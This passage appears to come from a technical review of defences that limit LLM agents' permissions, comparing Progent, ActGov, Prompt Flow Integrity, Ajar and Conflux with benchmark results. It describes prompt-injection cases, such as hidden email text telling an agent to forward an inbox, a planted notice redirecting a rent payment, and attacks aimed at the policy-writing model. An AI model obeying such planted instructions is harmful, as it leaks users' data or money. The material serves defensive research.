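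The problem gets worse as tasks are added. If ten tasks each needed four operations, with no overlap, the list would have 40 entries, and each task would run with 36 permissions (90%) it didn't need.

An operator can fit permissions to scheduled jobs by writing one list of permitted actions per job. But someone who types requests to an agent may ask for almost anything, and writing a list for each request could take longer than doing the task by hand.

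### Progent's rules

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a model writes the list and ordinary code enforces it. The details here follow the paper's May 2026 revision.

A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool, under conditions on the tool's arguments. A condition can compare numbers, look for a value in a list, check an array's length or match a text pattern, and a rule can join conditions with "and", "or" and "not". Suppose a support worker asks the shop's agent to refund order 4021. In Progent's notation, the policy might include:

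```
allow  read_order    when { order_id == 4021 }
allow  issue_refund  when { order_id == 4021 }
forbid issue_refund  when { not (amount <= 50) }
```

When the agent tries to call a tool, Progent checks that tool's forbid rules before its allow rules. It applies the first rule whose conditions are met, and if there is none, it blocks the call.

| Requested call | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refund €24 on order 4021 | Runs | The allow rule matches. |
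| Refund €240 on order 4021 | Blocked | The forbid rule matches first. |
| Refund €24 on order 4022 | Blocked | No rule matches. |
| Send an email | Blocked | No rule mentions the tool. |

A list of tool names would allow all three refunds or none of them. An allow rule in Progent grants permission, whereas one in Claude Code only removes a prompt.

Each rule can also set whether Progent ends the run, asks the user, or returns an error to the agent after a refusal. In their tests, Shi and colleagues used an error that included the reason for the refusal and an instruction to try other tools or arguments.

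An organisation can add fixed rules that apply to every task. Progent checks these first, and a rule written for one task can't permit what they forbid. The €50 limit should be one of these fixed rules, because the model that writes the policy could otherwise leave it out.

Such a policy adds little protection when the task includes `npm test`, because that command can run any code. A CI agent therefore still needs limits on the machine it runs on.

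### How a model writes and updates the policy

The model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools. Shi and colleagues assume the user is honest, so no attacker's text is present at this stage.

The request may not reveal everything the task needs, however. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email:

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
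2. The to-do list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes allowing the tools for reading email, looking up the account and posting.
3. The agent finds that the account is called `alice`, and the model restricts posting to that recipient.
4. One of the recent emails contains hidden text telling the agent to forward the inbox to an outsider. No rule allows sending email, so Progent blocks the attempt, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

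Step 2 adds permissions and step 3 removes some. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that P′ allows nothing that P didn't. Any other update is an expansion and needs approval.

To compare the policies, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. For each tool, the solver searches for arguments that P′ would accept and P would not. If the model lowered the refund limit from €50 to €30, the solver would find no such arguments. If the model raised it to €60, a refund of €55 would be an example, so the update would need approval. Between approvals, the policies can only shrink:

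A(P₀) ⊇ A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ …

Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement.

### If the model is misled

Progent uses the model to update policies in two stages. The model first decides whether a call could require an update, without seeing the call's result. It reads the result and writes a new policy only if the answer is yes, and at that point an attacker's text can influence it.

If the hidden email persuades the model to allow `send_email`, the solver identifies the change as an expansion and Progent asks for approval. Whether the attack succeeds then depends on the approver. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent's updates because they rely on the model to filter out malicious instructions. An approver who refuses harmful expansions removes much of that reliance, but it remains if the operator approves all expansions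 automatically.

The solver also can't correct a first policy that is too broad. If the model allows refunds on any order, an attacker who wants a refund on order 4022 doesn't need the policy to be expanded. A misled model can also do harm by narrowing a policy. It could allow posting only to the wrong Slack account, and Progent would apply the change without asking. The attacker would gain no new permission, but the user's summary would not arrive.

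### What Progent's own tests found

Shi and colleagues tested Progent mainly on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the material the agent reads. The agent and the policy writer both used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Attack success fell from 39.9% without a defence to 1.0% with Progent. On ASB, another benchmark of planted instructions, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9% with the same model. Shi and colleagues report that Progent preserved task completion on both benchmarks.

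In these runs, the researchers approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. When they tested the first policy alone on AgentDojo, without updates, attack success was 2.5%, so most of the protection came from the user's request. With a person reviewing the policies, it was 0%, but the researchers assumed the reviewer would never let a malicious recipient through. Only 6% of updates were expansions, which limits how often such a reviewer would have to decide.

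The researchers also tried attacks aimed at the policy writer, such as planted instructions to permit more tools. Even with automatic approval, these raised the attack success rate only slightly.

In the AgentDojo setup, fixed rules allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools for every task, so an agent could still read material it didn't need. The researchers left out two attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. They consider such attacks outside Progent's scope because the agent carries them out with calls that the task requires.

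On ASB, most of the attacks that got through used tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of legitimate ones. Handwritten rules stopped them all. The automatic policy writer had only the tools' descriptions to work from, whereas a person could specify which tools to trust.

### Longer tasks and larger sets of tools

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentDyn* that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan because of something it finds along the way. They built a harder benchmark of 60 tasks that all require replanning. An average task takes 7.1 steps and offers 33 tools, compared with about 3.5 steps and 20 tools in AgentDojo. The material the agent reads also includes instructions it should follow, such as a checkout page asking it to log in.

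Their results for Progent, published in February before the May revision, were much worse:

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, Progent | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 6.7% | 37.8% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 25.0% | 20.6% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60.0% | 13.3% | 11.9% | 0% |

With GPT-4o, the agent completed four tasks, down from 32. This makes the low attack rates less impressive, since an agent that can barely complete tasks can't do much for an attacker either.

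Li and colleagues found that Progent had trouble assigning accurate permissions when there were many tools. The errors built up over a long task until the policy blocked almost every useful tool. Even if errors were independent, a policy that allowed the necessary call 90% of the time at each step would allow every necessary call in 73% of three-step tasks (0.9³) and only 48% of seven-step tasks (0.9⁷). Progent derives each policy from the previous one, so a mistaken restriction can also persist.

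### ActGov: rules on history and sources

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, published in September, move most of the rule-writing to before the agent starts work. For each request, ActGov first determines the minimum tools and resources the task needs, and it blocks everything else. A call within that limit must then pass two further sets of rules:

- Hard invariants apply to every task. One blocks outgoing network actions that stem from untrusted, injected text.
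- Procedural obligations set conditions that the agent must meet first, for example when it is uncertain where an argument came from.

Suppose the shop's agent has issued the refund and is about to email a confirmation. A rule based on the tool's name can only allow or block the email. ActGov can also factor in whether the address came from the support worker or from a message that anyone could have sent.

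ActGov describes each call and its history with a fixed set of fields. Software fills in some of them directly, such as whether an earlier request for approval is still open. A model fills in others, such as the source of an address, by choosing from a short list of values. Ordinary code then applies the rules to the fields.

A model drafts the rules from tool descriptions, examples of normal tasks and records of failures. An SMT solver then searches for a combination of field values r and a decision v such that

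the rules produce v for r, and v violates a required safety property.

If the solver finds one, the model revises the rules. Once it finds none, an administrator reviews the rules, which then stay fixed while the agent runs. The proof covers the rules but not the values in the fields, so if the model records an attacker's address as the worker's, the rules will allow the email.

Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov and Progent with the same models on the same half of each benchmark's attack cases. Each cell gives the share of tasks completed without an attack, followed by the attack success rate:

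| Benchmark and model | No defence | Progent | ActGov |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, DeepSeek-v4-pro | 87.8% / 6.1% | 81.6% / 0.8% | 75.5% / 0% |
| AgentDojo, Qwen3.6-flash | 85.7% / 6.9% | 65.3% / 0.4% | 71.4% / 0% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o mini | 65.3% / 3.6% | 38.8% / 0% | 61.2% / 0% |
| AgentDyn, DeepSeek-v4-pro | 76.7% / 8.6% | 21.7% / 1.4% | 60.0% / 0.7% |
| AgentDyn, Qwen3.6-flash | 66.7% / 4.6% | 15.0% / 1.1% | 66.7% / 0.4% |
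| AgentDyn, GPT-4o mini | 46.7% / 11.1% | 3.3% / 1.8% | 43.3% / 0.7% |

ActGov's advantage is mainly in task completion. With DeepSeek-v4-pro, the difference in security on AgentDyn was two successful attacks versus four, out of 280 attack cases. The agent still completed 16.7 percentage points fewer AgentDyn tasks with ActGov than with no defence when using that model. On AgentDojo, the agent completed more tasks with Progent than with ActGov.

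The comparison favours ActGov in one respect, because Zhang and colleagues developed its rules on the other half of each benchmark's attack cases. GPT-5.5 drafted the rules over ten rounds, with human review. Progent derives its policy from the request without such preparation. The researchers split the cases by task-attack pair, so a task in the AgentDyn test may also have appeared during rule development with a different attack.

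When DeepSeek-v4-pro wrote the rules in five rounds without human review, the agent completed 53.3% of AgentDyn tasks, compared with 60.0% with review. With rules written by two other models, it completed only 28% and 32%. Attack success stayed below 1% in every case, so poorly written rules mostly denied the agent permissions it needed.

Rules prepared for one benchmark worked badly on the other. The agent completed 10.0% of AgentDyn tasks with rules from AgentDojo, and 22.4% of AgentDojo tasks with rules from AgentDyn. No attack succeeded in either case, as expected, because the system refuses what its rules don't cover. An operator who adds a new set of tools would therefore have to prepare new rules before the agent could use those tools well.

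### Following where data came from

Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent can leak data using only permitted calls, for example by reading a sensitive file and then sending an email. Software that records where data came from can block that combination while still allowing each call on its own, which a list that checks each call separately can't do.

Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, build their whole design on such records. Prompt Flow Integrity divides the work between a trusted agent, which has the user's permissions, and an untrusted agent, which has few or none. Suppose a user asks for recent news and wants a summary emailed to a colleague:

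1. The trusted agent searches the web.
2. The software stores the results and gives the trusted agent only a placeholder, such as `#DATA0`. Instructions hidden in an article can't influence an agent that never receives the article.
3. The trusted agent asks the untrusted agent for a summary. The untrusted agent reads the article, and its summary comes back as another placeholder.
4. The trusted agent requests an email with that placeholder as the body.
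5. The software alerts the user, because untrusted data is about to enter an operation that the untrusted agent may not perform.

If the user had asked the agent to email entries from a calendar marked as trusted, there would have been no alert. An action allowlist would treat the two cases alike if the tool and the recipient were the same. The software also prompts the user before letting the trusted agent follow instructions in untrusted text, such as an installation guide from the web.

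The software tracks untrusted data into sensitive operations, but it doesn't check whether private, trusted data is going to the right person. If the model picks the wrong recipient for the calendar by mistake, these checks won't catch it.

Kim and colleagues tested the defence with GPT-4o on their modified version of AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded in 81.4% of tasks without the defence and in none with it, but task completion fell from 81.4% to 61.9%. These results can't be compared directly with Progent's because the tasks and attacks were changed. In about three-quarters of the failures examined across four models, the trusted agent had misused a placeholder or asked the untrusted agent a poor question.

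The figure of zero successful attacks also depends on the user. Kim and colleagues counted an attack as failed whenever the software raised an alert, because the user might then refuse. Most people in Anthropic's tester study did not refuse, so some of these attacks would probably succeed in practice.

### What the evaluations leave out

An attack success rate covers only the calls that the agent tried. If the model ignores an instruction to make a harmful transfer, the test counts this as a success for the defence, even if the defence would have allowed the transfer. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Ajar* by testing the defence directly on calls that the agent never made.

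In one AgentDojo task, a user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and change a standing payment to the new rent. This requires updating payment 7, but an attacker has planted an instruction in the notice to update payment 6 so that the money goes to the attacker. Both updates use the same tool, so a defence that checks only tool names must either allow both or block both.

Ajar offers the defence many such calls at each stage of the task. It measures excess permission as

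Σ w(c) over the unnecessary calls that the defence allows ÷ Σ w(c) over all the unnecessary calls offered,

where w(c) is a weight for potential harm. The weight is 1 for a reversible read of the user's own data, 3 for a reversible action that affects someone else, 9 for an irreversible action that affects only the user, and 27 for an irreversible one that involves money or another person. Missing permission is the share of necessary calls that the defence refuses.

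The paper's sample for the rent task has six unnecessary calls, with weights of 27, 3, 3, 1, 1 and 1. A defence that allowed only the money transfer would score 27/36, or 75%, while one that allowed only the other five would score 9/36, or 25%. A simple count of the allowed calls would reverse the ranking. The weights are a judgement, though, and an operator who cared most about confidentiality might weight reads more heavily.

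Sharma and colleagues tested five defences, including Progent and Claude Code's auto mode. Two of them left almost the same amount of excess permission but differed by 37 percentage points in the share of tasks that agents completed, so task completion can't substitute for measuring excess permission directly. The excess also varied with the model making the decisions and when the researchers repeated the same questions, so a single run may give a misleading score.

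In their review, Surapani and colleagues also recommend reporting false refusals, the effort needed to write policies, and how well a defence withstands attackers who adapt to it. Completion rates measure false refusals only indirectly, because an agent may work around a wrong refusal or fail for an unrelated reason.

They also want evaluations to count the burden on users. Prompt Flow Integrity raised 1.49 alerts per task on AgentDojo, compared with 4.11 for a system that asked about every call. Even at the lower rate, a user would see 50 alerts after about 34 tasks, enough for attention to fall as it did in Anthropic's tester study. Kim and colleagues say their alerts had no false positives, meaning that untrusted data was entering a sensitive operation each time. A user who had asked for the news summary might still consider the alert unnecessary.

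Extra model calls also cause delay. Prompt Flow Integrity raised the average time per task from 5.5 to 8.9 seconds on AgentDojo and nearly doubled the amount of text the models processed. On a set of shell tasks, the time roughly tripled, from 3.2 to 9.9 seconds. A few seconds matter little in a CI run but may matter more to an engineer questioning an agent during an outage.

The last item is compatibility with the identity systems organisations already use. Surapani and colleagues note that cloud permissions can limit which services an agent may call but don't record which task justifies a call or what the requester authorised. For example, a policy might permit a refund only on order 4021, while the agent's credential permits refunds on every order. Benchmarks with simulated tools don't test for such mismatches.

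*Conflux* (2026), published in November, starts from the organisation's existing access-control system. An action may go ahead only if everyone whose input influenced it has permission to perform it. If p₁ to pₖ are those people or accounts, the permitted set is

A(p₁) ∩ A(p₂) ∩ … ∩ A(pₖ).

If a customer's message leads the shop's agent to propose a refund, this rule blocks the refund, because customers can't issue refunds themselves. That stops an attacker who writes to the shop. Applied strictly, the rule would also block a legitimate refund when a support worker had asked the agent to deal with the customer's complaint, so *Conflux* adds separate rules for consent and delegation. The guarantee depends on accurate records of who influenced each action. The AgentDojo runs covered only read-only operations, so they didn't test a case like the refund.
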